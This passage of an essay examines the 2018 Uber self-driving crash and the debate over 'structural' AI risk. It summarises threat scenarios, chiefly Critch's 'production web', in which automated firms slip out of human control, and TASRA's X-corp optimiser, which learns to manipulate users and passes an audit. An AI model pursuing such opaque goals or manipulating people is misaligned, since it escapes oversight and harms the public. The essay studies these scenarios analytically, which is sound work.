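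The NTSB's report contains no finding about careers, the chief executive or the market, so the essay's claim about motives is less secure than the timeline. This doesn't refute the essay, because the investigators concentrated on the sequence of events and safety procedures, and Uber was a formal party to the investigation and supplied much of the evidence. The essay also leaves out the person in the driver's seat.

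### The crash as an accident

On the accident view, the car failed because its perception and braking were inadequate, and the remedy is better engineering. Uber's engineers then made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians who cross anywhere, and removed the one-second wait. They also changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, which suggests the incompatibility had been solvable all along. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

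In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, objected to the word "accident" because he thought the crash was predictable. (Safety researchers later argued about the same word.) There is good evidence for his view. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and the company trained operators to watch for them, using motorised dummies on a closed course. People at Uber therefore knew that pedestrians cross where they shouldn't, but they deployed software that didn't allow for it.

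### The operator's fault

Rafaela Vasquez, the operator, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Records show that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, including most of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors.

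Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reported. Prosecutors never charged Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal.

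On this view, the remedies are punishment, better training and closer supervision. Uber already had cameras filming its operators but rarely checked the recordings. When it did check, it found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year, dismissed nine and retrained the others. After the crash, it installed a system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds.

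Those 18 cases suggest that the problem was wider than one careless employee. People are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and they get worse as it becomes more reliable. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and faulted Uber for not guarding against it. Uber had also removed a safeguard a few months earlier by cutting the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, with no experience in that role.

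Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes what may have happened to Vasquez. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, and this protects the system's reputation. Elish posted a first version of the paper in 2016, before the crash. She was suspicious of assurances that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine, because in practice many people share control, while courts still look for one person who has it.

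The idea fits Vasquez only in part. She had a working brake, a clear view and a rule against using her phone, so she had control over the last few seconds. But she didn't control how many operators sat in the car, when the software would brake, or whether anyone checked that operators were paying attention. She was at fault, but the criminal case concentrated the blame on the person with the least say over how Uber ran its tests. Instead of punishment, Elish's idea suggests assigning responsibility according to who controlled what.

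### Pressure on the company

A structural explanation has to account for why competent people at Uber accepted these risks. The best evidence in the NTSB's report is Uber's decision to remove the second operator from each car. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the work, and that having one operator per car allowed it to put more test cars on the road. This looks like a company trading safety for speed, as we would expect from the essay's argument, though it doesn't show who or what was pressing Uber to move faster.

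However, competition did not force the decision. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people per car. A defender of the structural view could plausibly reply that Uber was under more pressure because its unit was in danger of closing. But this makes the managers who threatened to close the unit part of the explanation, and they could have decided differently.

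The crash also does badly on the essay's own rough test, because a change in one agent's behaviour could well have prevented it. Herzberg would probably have lived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and her chances would have been much better if a manager had kept the second operator or an engineer had found a way to leave Volvo's automatic braking on. The structural view applies better to this type of crash than to this particular one. Several dozen companies were testing self-driving cars in the United States. The NTSB noted that the others could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had, so a more careful Uber would not have made them more careful.

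The structural remedy is therefore a rule that applies to every company. The NTSB found that Arizona had no process for reviewing the safety of tests and that federal regulators relied on voluntary reports, which they did not evaluate. It recommended making both the reports and the review compulsory. Pennsylvania, influenced by the crash, had already issued guidance in July 2018. Under that guidance, companies testing above 25 mph had to use two operators or give a single operator enhanced training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state applied and used two operators. Nobody has shown that the guidance prevented any crashes, but it changed how companies ran their tests without requiring any of them to give up an advantage to a rival.

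### Who decided that she should not be there?

A constructivist would start with the software's categories. Its designers decided that crossing the road was something pedestrians do at crossings. Arizona law has much the same rule, which Herzberg was breaking. The NTSB listed her crossing as a contributing factor and thought methamphetamine had possibly impaired her judgement. But the law also requires drivers to take care to avoid any pedestrian on any road, and the designers reproduced the pedestrian's duty more faithfully than the driver's. Even the word "jaywalker" was popularised partly by American motoring groups in the 1910s and 1920s, when they wanted pedestrians to keep out of the way of cars.

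The street's central reservation had signs forbidding people to cross, but also a decorative brick path that looked like a walkway, and the nearest crossing was 380 feet away. Pedestrians had used that stretch before, according to Streetsblog USA. After Herzberg's death, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on and added more signs, while Uber taught its software to expect people there. The city treated pedestrians in the road as the problem, while Uber's engineers treated the car's failure to expect them as the problem. Pinch and Bijker described a similar pattern in the history of the bicycle, where different groups saw different problems in the same machine.

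Arizona's governor opened the state's roads to the tests by executive order in 2015, without requiring companies to apply. In December 2016, after California had revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars, he publicly invited the company to Arizona. Eight days after the crash, he suspended its tests by letter. States did compete, but in this case one official helped to create that competition and had the power to stop a company's tests.

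The test cars endangered people who had not agreed to take part. Passengers had chosen to take the free rides Uber offered in the cars until November 2017, and Vasquez had taken a job. Herzberg, who had no home address, had agreed to nothing, and neither had anyone else who walked along that road. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later restatement of the essay's argument written with Jess Whittlestone, mistakenly says that the crash killed a passenger. The error doesn't affect its point about trading safety for performance, but it matters a great deal to a constructivist, because a passenger, unlike Herzberg, would at least have accepted a ride.

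The remedies here are to let people who use the streets help set the terms of a test before it begins, including where it happens, how fast the cars go and what safeguards apply, and to let them refuse it. However, consultation is slow, the people who turn up may not represent those most exposed, and someone without a home is especially easy to leave out.

### What the structural account can absorb

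A structural analyst can address several of these questions without changing method. The governor's invitation and the prospect of losing a company to another state are both incentives. The analyst can ask whether deadlines led engineers to postpone the difficult case of people crossing between junctions. Even Herzberg's lack of consent is partly a structural matter. If a company gains from testing on public roads while strangers bear much of the danger, it has too little reason to be careful, and liability law can correct that by making it pay for the harm it causes. The essay didn't do this analysis, but its approach allows it.

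Other questions, such as how sensitive the brakes should be, need a judgement about values. A car that brakes for every shadow is unpleasant to ride in and may cause a collision from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in self-driving mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute these to false alarms. A car that brakes less readily will hit more pedestrians. Studying incentives can explain why engineers chose a particular setting, and measurements can show how many people each setting would hurt, but neither can determine how much discomfort or danger to people in cars is worth accepting to protect people on foot.

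Consent makes the problem harder. Suppose that road tests will kill five bystanders but bring safer cars forward by enough to save 500 people. A structural analyst can look for ways to reduce those five deaths. But a better model of incentives will not settle whether a company may expose bystanders to that risk without asking them, for a benefit that goes mostly to others, because that depends on what people are owed. It will not settle who should decide, either. These are the framing and authority objections, and they remain even if the structural account of the crash is completely right.

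A risk analysis doesn't have to answer every political question to be useful, and the crash supports this defence. The NTSB took no position on whether cities should have self-driving cars, but its recommendations would still have made tests safer. Uber's engineers did not need a theory of consent to make the software recognise someone crossing the road. If they had waited for the public to agree on one, another pedestrian might have died in the meantime.

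But this answers the charge that the structural perspective is useless, and few of its critics need to make that charge. It doesn't support the reply that the perspective already covers what they ask for. The argument also works best when someone else is dealing with the political questions, and there is little sign that anyone in Arizona was. When the NTSB published its report, the state had not changed its requirements for tests. The board recommended that a group of experts review companies' applications, which would probably catch a plan as poor as Uber's, but it did not recommend including people who walk on the test roads in the review.

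## 2020 to 2025: How safety researchers developed and disputed the idea

Safety researchers kept using the idea of structure after 2019 but disagreed about what it meant. Some versions answer much of the constructivist critique, and at least one is open to a new objection. A defender who replies that safety researchers already think structurally therefore has to say which version they mean.

### A perspective or a category?

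In January 2022 Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, and Jess Whittlestone tried to settle the meaning of "structural risk" in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, after seeing people use the term for somewhat different ideas. They treated structure mainly as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. Taking this perspective means asking which incentives make even competent, well-meaning people more likely to cause harm. Suppose researchers publish a language model because their careers depend on publications, and a propagandist uses it to mass-produce false news. This is misuse, but the researchers' incentives helped make the model available.

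If any risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, or how much effort should go into reducing "structural risk". Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how much a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. They also describe two groups of risks that the structural perspective highlights: AI risks with structural causes, and dangers outside AI that AI makes worse. For example, misinformation that is cheap to produce can make it harder for countries to respond together to a crisis. But they warn that both groups overlap with accidents and misuse.

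Clarke and Whittlestone define structure through incentives alone, which is narrower than the original definition. Zwetsloot and Dafoe had also asked whether a technology leaves rivals more uncertain about each other. Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war because each misreads the other. The problem there is what the governments believe, which is what Wendt and other constructivists study, although an analyst could stretch the word "incentive" to cover it. The narrower definition is tidier, but it moves the idea further from the constructivists' concerns.

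Other writers treated structure as a category of risk anyway. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a paper on the European Union's AI law, lists structural risk alongside accident and misuse risks and cites the 2019 essay for it.

Clarke later became less keen on sorting risks into categories. A reader objected that his post was too ready to describe the Uber crash as partly an accident, since the engineers must have realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke mostly agreed, and added that the sorting now seemed to him a confusing abstraction. When something goes wrong, the cause is malice, incompetence or incentives, often in a complicated mixture, and it is unclear what it would mean for a risk to be "mostly" one of them.

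In the same discussion, a commenter noted that lawyers use a finer scale. They distinguish between people who intend a harm, know it will be a side effect, knowingly risk it, should have known about it, or could not have known. A lawyer might call Uber's failure to allow for jaywalkers negligent or even reckless. This scale is good for grading what people did, but it can't explain why several competent people in one company took the same risk, which analysts of incentives try to explain.

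### A process that does not depend on who carries it out

Clarke and Whittlestone noted that Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, had published essentially the same idea in March 2021. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of who carries out each step. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It may even be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep just one friend from going.

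His main scenario, the "production web", applies this to an economy:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language and planning, and competing companies build it into software that advises managers.
2. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff for them. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities trade mostly with one another, because they agree deals faster. Together with companies whose robots can build almost anything, they no longer need supplies from outside the group.
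4. Software and robots replace the remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
5. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content. Competition law looks at whether consumers are better off, and they are, since goods are very cheap. Nobody can bring a case.
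6. People finally realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, but they now depend on the companies and can't stop them. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out.

Critch then changes who does what but keeps the same ending. In one variant, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate too and governments demand regular reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and the others either follow or fall behind.

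Critch offers two explanations of the disaster and thinks both are correct, much as chemistry and biology both describe a body. One is that many agents each played a significant part, which suggests making sure that every AI system and company strongly prefers human survival. The other is that competitive pressure gradually took control away from people, which suggests reducing the pressure. This second explanation relies on what Critch calls a control loop, and he thought Zwetsloot and Dafoe had paid too little attention to such loops. In this loop, competition corrects departures from the trend towards automation. If one company keeps its human managers, it loses business to faster rivals, and the trend resumes.

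The variants illustrate the idea but aren't evidence for it, because Critch wrote all the endings. The disaster also depends on more than competition, since software that did what the companies' owners wanted would presumably not let them suffocate. In Critch's story, the companies' real goals are opaque, a by-product of tuning software for productive business. Better technical work on AI goals could therefore prevent this particular disaster, even if competition continued. Critch also mentions policy research that found races towards higher standards as well as lower ones, and differences between industries, so competition doesn't always push in the direction his story requires.

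A shorter scenario is harder to fix in this way. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens total retaliation. One system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. Everyone dies, whether the machines retaliate automatically or human officers do it, following public instructions to act on what the system reports. Better sensors would help, but putting a person in the loop would do little good while the policy of answering threats with threats remains.

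Describing a process without its agents makes it easy to leave out the people who keep it going. The production web scenario has countries relaxing their rules, but it includes no minister who decides to do so and no company that lobbies for it. The idea doesn't require leaving these people out. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop it, explained in comments on the post that looking at structure means asking whether there are monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured their regulators. He thought disaster would most likely come through market failures that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI companies. Legislators and judges make antitrust law, so Gilbert's version comes close to meeting the fixed-structure objection.

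Critch acknowledged a debt to sociology, where scholars use the concept of a "field" to explain people's behaviour by their surroundings. He also complained that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were doing most of the work on such processes, while technical researchers concerned with extinction gave them too little attention. This is only one insider's impression, but it is some evidence against the claim that the whole AI safety field had widened by then, because Critch had no wish to help the field's critics.

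### Is anyone to blame?

Part of the argument about the word "structural" concerned blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, David Krueger (2023) says he thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI (the danger that humanity will die out or permanently lose its potential) is structural, as with climate change. He expects developers to deploy AI recklessly unless they are regulated. He argues that calling the result an accident makes an obvious danger sound unpredictable, which excuses people who should have known better. The word "misuse" suggests a villain, although almost nobody wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

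Krueger recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a good primer, but his claim about "the large majority" treats structure as a category with a size, which they had advised against.

Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that "structural" seemed to him to suggest a lack of blame more than "accident" did. When a product fails, people who call it an accident often ask why the manufacturer didn't prevent it. For example, they call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Shah wrote that "structural" feels more like saying "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong." He agreed that outside such cases "accident" does suggest a lack of blame. Krueger called this a good point but still thought "structural" was often the better description. He worried that people would otherwise conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and overlook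 the incentives to be less careful.

Ordinary usage doesn't settle whether "accident" implies that no one is to blame. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, which is an accident even though the driver is plainly at fault. Another reader answered that people who work on road safety are abandoning the word because it sounds like an excuse.

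Shah's point about "structural" matters more, because several definitions support it. The forum post *What we're missing* defines structural risks as those for which nobody in particular can be blamed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes them as harms "where no single agent is at fault". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) similarly argues that AI organisations may drift towards failure "not through negligence or malice".

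Such definitions mix a claim about causes with a claim about blame. Reforming one of ten reckless firms may barely lower the chance of disaster, but that doesn't make the firms blameless, and a minister who ignored a warning about them may be at fault too.

The dispute therefore bears on the fixed-structure objection, which is that analysts should name the people who maintain a pressure and could change it. If a risk counts as structural only when nobody is to blame, an analyst who finds a culprit has a reason to classify the case as something else. The cases still called structural will be those that look as if no one caused them. An analyst could still name a legislature that can change a rule without blaming it for the rule, but a definition that rules out fault gives analysts little encouragement to look for people who could make such changes.

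Krueger's version avoids this problem because he thinks both that the risk is structural and that people are to blame for it. He was also willing to consider going without artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities), an option the 2019 essay had not considered. He told Byrnes that countries which coordinate well could forgo dangerous technology indefinitely, and he thought "never build it" would be easier to agree on than "don't build it until it is safe". Byrnes thought people might manage to delay the technology for a while, but not forever.

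Krueger took a narrower approach to values, however. When a reader mentioned operators who might use AI for unsavoury purposes, he answered that the discussion should generally focus on human extinction, because other harms easily become "too political" and make coordination harder. This may be a sensible tactic, but a critic could fairly reply that leaving out harms because people disagree about them is itself a political choice, and one that suits whoever benefits from those harms.

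### Sorting risks by who is accountable

Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, soon proposed a scheme that could have settled much of this. *TASRA* (2023) sorts large-scale risks from AI by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. The method comes from safety engineering, where a fault tree divides a machine's possible failures into branches that together cover every case. Critch and Russell admit that covering every case is not enough, since sorting risks by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would also do that and teach us nothing.

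"TASRA", a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, lists six types of societal-scale risk from AI. In "diffusion of responsibility", no one in particular is mainly responsible for the technology that does the harm. In the next two, a technology has a bigger or a worse effect than its creators expected. "Willful indifference" covers creators who don't care about the moral consequences. The last two are weaponisation by criminals and by states.

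Willful indifference is the useful addition. In the story that illustrates it, a company, X-corp, uses an automated system to test product changes and keep those that attract more users. The system learns to make users cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. An outside audit finds nothing, because nobody can interpret the system and no law requires it to be interpretable. Profit and weak regulation explain much of this, but the managers are still at fault. With this scheme, Krueger could have blamed developers without implying that they were villains. Shah could have used it to discuss incentives while making clear that some people were in the wrong.

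It is hard to decide which cases belong under diffusion of responsibility. Critch and Russell's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. Yet in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulation that they said had contributed to the crash. How much he contributed is disputed, but the case suggests that "no one in particular" may only mean that investigators have not yet found who was responsible. The same doubt applies to the production web, which Critch and Russell retell under this heading, because a stricter reader could classify the boards' decision to hand their companies over to software as willful indifference.

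The paper is better than the earlier post at describing how people keep a structure in place. Critch and Russell point out that the fossil fuel industry is hard to regulate partly because oil companies have interfered with regulation in many jurisdictions, and they warn that an AI industry could behave similarly. They don't examine what AI companies were already doing in 2023, but they treat the industry's power as something companies work to protect.

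Critch and Russell also widen the range of harms. In one of their stories, employers use an algorithm to reject applicants who it predicts will be arrested. Some of those people can't find work and steal to get by, the police use the same algorithm to choose suspects, and the arrests confirm its predictions. But Critch and Russell justify including racism and misinformation in a paper about catastrophe by calling them risk factors for humanity's ability to function and survive. An applicant rejected by a racist algorithm has been wronged whether or not the rejection weakens civilisation.

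To prevent such outcomes, Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. They also want one or more institutions to monitor computing activity worldwide and check that people can still shut down automated industries. They recognise that this would involve "value judgements at a global scale", for which they propose a new discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. They leave open whether the general public, government agencies, an international charity or a professional body should see the reports. Because they look mainly to experts to deal with these value judgements, they leave the authority objection unanswered.

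### Races, organisations and feedback loops

Also in 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside classified AI risks without a structural category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists their four categories as malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. These categories separate pressure between organisations from failure within an organisation.

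The Uber crash shows why this helps. The lack of a safety division was an organisational failing that Uber's own managers could have fixed. If Uber cut the number of operators to keep up with competitors, that was an effect of the race, and a manager who resisted might have suffered for it. But the word "race" draws attention to the competitors and away from the investors and governments that help decide the rules and what the winner gets.

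Chin writes that people also often use "structural" for risks that develop along non-linear paths, as when a minor disruption spreads through a tightly organised supply chain and brings it down. Chin treats the number of agents involved as a separate question. Someone who follows this usage and looks for cascades and feedback may therefore classify a disaster differently from someone who follows Google DeepMind's definition and looks for several agents.

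Kyle Kilian's *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (2024, revised May 2025) sets out the most elaborate version of the idea, in which feedback is central. He wrote it for policymakers and national security professionals. Kilian agrees with Clarke that structure is clearer as a perspective, but he also defines categories. An "antecedent structural cause" is a social condition that comes before the danger, such as a race that leads a company to release an untested model. An "antecedent AI system cause" starts with the technology, as when AI makes it easier for someone without expertise to design a weapon. "Deleterious feedback loops" arise when the two kinds of cause reinforce each other.

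His main feedback loop is between companies and governments. Companies hurry to release systems because they fear their competitors. Governments invest because they fear one another, and their money intensifies the race between companies. China removes barriers between civilian and military research, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips. Chinese buyers turn to a black market, China speeds up its own chip production, and each side trusts the other less.

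Kilian traces these dynamics to trust, power and incentives at levels ranging from individuals and companies to states and the world. He gives power more attention than the other versions do. A government in a hurry buys from the few leading companies and becomes dependent on them. Kilian, citing the industry critic Meredith Whittaker, calls this a subtle form of state capture. He also observes that journalists and watchdogs often lack the access or expertise to examine military AI. His paper partly answers critics who ask who gains from a race.

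Kilian also argues that if recommendation algorithms manipulate what voters believe, the voters' apparent consent doesn't remove the ethical problem, because the manipulation has damaged their ability to judge their own interests. Researchers dispute how much these algorithms change political opinions, and Kilian states the effect too confidently, but he does give reasons for his value judgment that such manipulation is harmful.

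Kilian's treatment of open-source AI is less satisfactory. Many developers believe in publishing their models for anyone to use, and Kilian counts this norm as a structural cause of danger because hostile states and criminals can use the models too. He acknowledges the opposing view of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that restricting models concentrates power. Kilian calls such concerns valid and allows for degrees of openness. But he lists openness as a cause of risk without also listing secrecy, which largely prejudges the dispute.

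Much of what Kilian recommends would also help institutions cope with instability. He wants them to learn from shocks and grow stronger through them, and he proposes simulations and scenario exercises to prepare for surprises. This is prudent if nobody can stop the race, but he says much less about who could stop it.

### The versions against the four objections

The table applies the tests for the four objections to each version's way of analysing or sorting risks, not to everything its proponents have written.

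| Version of "structural" | Scope | Framing | Fixed structure | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives as a perspective (Clarke and Whittlestone) | Met | Not met; takes the list of harms as given | Partly met; seeks to change incentives but doesn't ask who set them | Not met |
| Processes that don't depend on who acts (Critch) | Met | Not met; extinction is the harm throughout | Partly met, mainly where Gilbert brings in monopoly and antitrust law | Not met |
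| Reckless choices under bad incentives (Krueger) | Met | Partly met; gives a reason for concentrating on extinction | Partly met; blames developers and considers going without the technology | Not met |
| Harm for which nobody is to blame (*What we're missing*) | Partly met; points to competition between states | Not met | Not met; discourages the search for those responsible | Not met |
| Risks sorted by accountability (*TASRA*) | Met | Partly met; admits that value judgements are needed | Partly met; asks who is responsible and describes how industries resist regulation | Not met; leaves open who should oversee AI |
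| Race and organisational failure as separate headings (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside) | Met | Not met by the headings themselves | Partly met; organisational failure points to managers, but a race points to nobody in particular | Not met by the headings themselves |
| Drivers and feedback loops (Kilian) | Met | Partly met; explains why manipulation is wrong even when voters accept it | Partly met; describes who gains power but mostly plans for adaptation | Partly met; defends democratic oversight but gives the public no part in defining the risks |

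## 2023 to 2026: Which safety research the critics examined

Whether critics attack an outdated target depends on what they read. Some of the critics who wrote between 2023 and 2026 make this easy to check. One team read 81 papers and published the list, and another analysed a single text from each camp. Others wrote short pieces without saying which research they had in mind. A recent text can also be a bad choice if it is untypical.

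### An editorial in *Science* and a workshop at Stanford

On 14 July 2023, the journal *Science* published *AI safety on whose terms?*, a one-page editorial by Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large AI models. The biggest AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson objected that "the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety is inadequate" and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers.

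Their claim depends on the word "prevailing". The 2019 essay and Critch's scenarios don't refute it, because a technical agenda can prevail while some people work on other things. Settling the matter would require counting researchers or money, and an editorial has no room for that. But people inside the field have said similar things. Almost a year later, in *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Critch (2024) told fellow researchers that no area of technical work lets them stop worrying about corporate ethics or geopolitics. In the subtitle, he said he was dispelling "the myth of per se technical safety", which suggests he thought many of his colleagues believed it.

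In March 2025 Curtis, Iyer and colleagues published *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which cites the editorial and proposes topics that would "extend AI safety work to incorporate sociotechnical framings". David Krueger, a co-author, already knew the idea of structural risk, having called most existential risk structural two years earlier. His decision to sign a plan for extending the field suggests that he thought it was too narrow.

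Lazar also helped organise a workshop at Stanford University on 16 and 17 November 2023, which brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. According to Valenzuela and Harding's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), he opened it by calling for technical work that also takes account of "incentive structures and power relations". Zwetsloot and Dafoe covered incentives thoroughly in 2019 but said much less about power.

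One speaker, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed that a technical argument about safety can also be an argument for including more people. He and Simon Zhuang had proved, under some assumptions, that a system which optimises only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person much worse off. Hadfield-Menell extended this to many people who care about different things. Suppose software divides 100 units of effort equally among four things, each of which matters to a different group. If its objective counts only three of them, it scores higher by moving the fourth group's 25 units to the others. If it can also use up that group's clean air or free time to benefit the others, it will, so the fourth group loses what it had as well as missing out on the gains.

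This argument is useful to the critics because it starts from premises that many technical researchers already accept. It relies on the assumption that the things people want are independent of one another, and members of the audience doubted that this holds in real systems. It also supports only part of the authority objection, because the developer could find out what the fourth group wants and add it to the objective without giving the group any say.

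Two companies described projects that did give outsiders a say. Researchers from Google DeepMind held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino Americans to work out rules for a language model. The groups' rules differed in important ways from the ones developers had written. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic reported that about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, voted on principles for a model and proposed new ones. When the company trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own, the two performed equally well and the public's version was slightly less biased.

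These projects partly meet the authority test, because people outside the company changed a product. But those people had power only over how a chatbot should answer. The companies still decided whether to hold such an exercise, and at Google DeepMind the researchers turned the discussions into rules. Participants at the workshop questioned whether private companies should lead such processes. Marie-Therese Png of the University of Oxford wanted affected communities, especially those in poorer countries that supply cheap labour for AI, to share in decisions about what counts as a risk. She admitted that it was unclear who could speak for many of these communities.

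### The community behind the research

Shazeda Ahmed of the University of California, Los Angeles, opened the workshop with research on how AI safety became a field. She and her co-authors published it in the journal *First Monday* in 2024 as *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is a community with its own vocabulary, founding texts and ways of deciding what it knows.

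The study looks at what holds this community together. Researchers post their work on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where other members respond quickly. Moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute to the Alignment Forum, so it partly serves as an academic journal. Advice from 80,000 Hours directs people into the field. Forecasters predict when powerful AI will arrive, and their work attracts recruits, especially when AI progresses faster than predicted. Companies and non-profits funded by effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) produce much of the research. Prize competitions attract outsiders, though Valenzuela and Harding report that Ahmed thought the competitions mattered least.

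Ahmed and her co-authors looked where structural arguments were being published. Critch published his argument about social models on the Alignment Forum, and 80,000 Hours published Dafoe's long account of competition between states. But Ahmed's study is about how a community forms and maintains itself. It doesn't measure how many members study institutions, so it can't show whether the field widened.

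It tells us more about authority. Members of a forum can discuss monopolies and arms races at length while the same moderators decide whose contributions count. All academic fields, including STS, have gatekeepers, so this alone is a mild criticism, but it becomes more serious when governments rely on one such community for advice about risks to everybody. Ahmed also suggested that fairness researchers could learn from how well AI safety had built its community.

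### Eighty-one papers about catastrophe

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) offer the most systematic evidence for the critics. They asked what people assume when they predict that AI will escape human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic publications, for papers on AI that mentioned existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and for papers on "rogue" or "uncontrollable" AI.

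The search returned 233 records, 159 from Scopus and 74 from Web of Science. Removing duplicates left 188. The team kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers themselves. At least two of the three authors read each paper in the final sample and used a shared list of questions to record how it defined AI, how it treated probability and time, and which social conditions it discussed.

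Many of the papers described AI as a rival to humans, and a considerable number defined dangerous AI by consciousness or other inner states that are hard to observe. The papers often estimated probabilities and dates. One philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation seem precise and give the writers who produce them the status of experts. Their criticism is a version of both the framing objection and the authority objection.

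The critics found that "almost no contribution in the corpus" did justice to the economic, material or institutional background of AI, and this finding matters most for the reply. Most papers presented AI as an agent whose abilities keep growing. The critics name a few exceptions. David Thorstad pointed out that chips run into physical limits and that research is becoming less productive. Beth Singler examined how stories about an AI apocalypse affect people's ideas about themselves. Dominic Leggett compared runaway AI with corporate capitalism, which he described as a machine that already manipulates people and whose only goal is a return on capital.

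But the design excluded almost everything the reply relies on. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their 2019 essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security. The later versions of the structural idea, from Critch's scenarios to Kilian's feedback loops, first appeared as forum posts or preprints. The team also dropped papers that mentioned existential risk only briefly. Someone who studies incentives may well treat extinction as one possible outcome among several, which is how the 2019 essay treated nuclear war, monopoly and lost privacy.

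Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected peer-reviewed papers to contain better arguments than the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate the debate. If even the careful papers ignore institutions, the careless ones probably do too. That inference would be good in most fields, but it is weaker in AI safety, where some of the most careful work on institutions never appeared in a journal. Bareis and colleagues do acknowledge that their databases miss some views, and remark that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere".

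The sample may also contain more structural work than the article suggests. The article cites *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (2019), by Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk, and *Artificial Canaries* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, as examples of papers that mention a survey of AI experts. Perry and Uuk's whole argument is that politics and administration limit which AI policies a government can adopt. Cremer and Whittlestone look for early warning signs that could support democratic governance of AI, and Whittlestone later co-wrote the 2022 post on structural risk. The article doesn't discuss what either paper contributes on institutions.

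A handful of papers out of 81 would still be "almost none", so these examples don't overturn the finding. But they suggest the team may have been looking for the conditions under which companies build AI, such as investment and access to chips, and given less credit to papers about how governments control it. Other researchers can check this by repeating the coding with the *Full list of literature corpus* (2025), which the team also released.

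The search terms also affect which papers a review finds. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a peer-reviewed model of how rival teams skimp on safety to finish first. Its abstract uses the term "AI-disaster", which wasn't a search phrase, and Bareis and colleagues don't cite it. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reviewed academic papers on a different question and found 13 categories of risk, including threats to democracy and fundamental rights as well as loss of control. The two reviews are compatible, because a few papers are enough to establish a category even if most writers ignore it.

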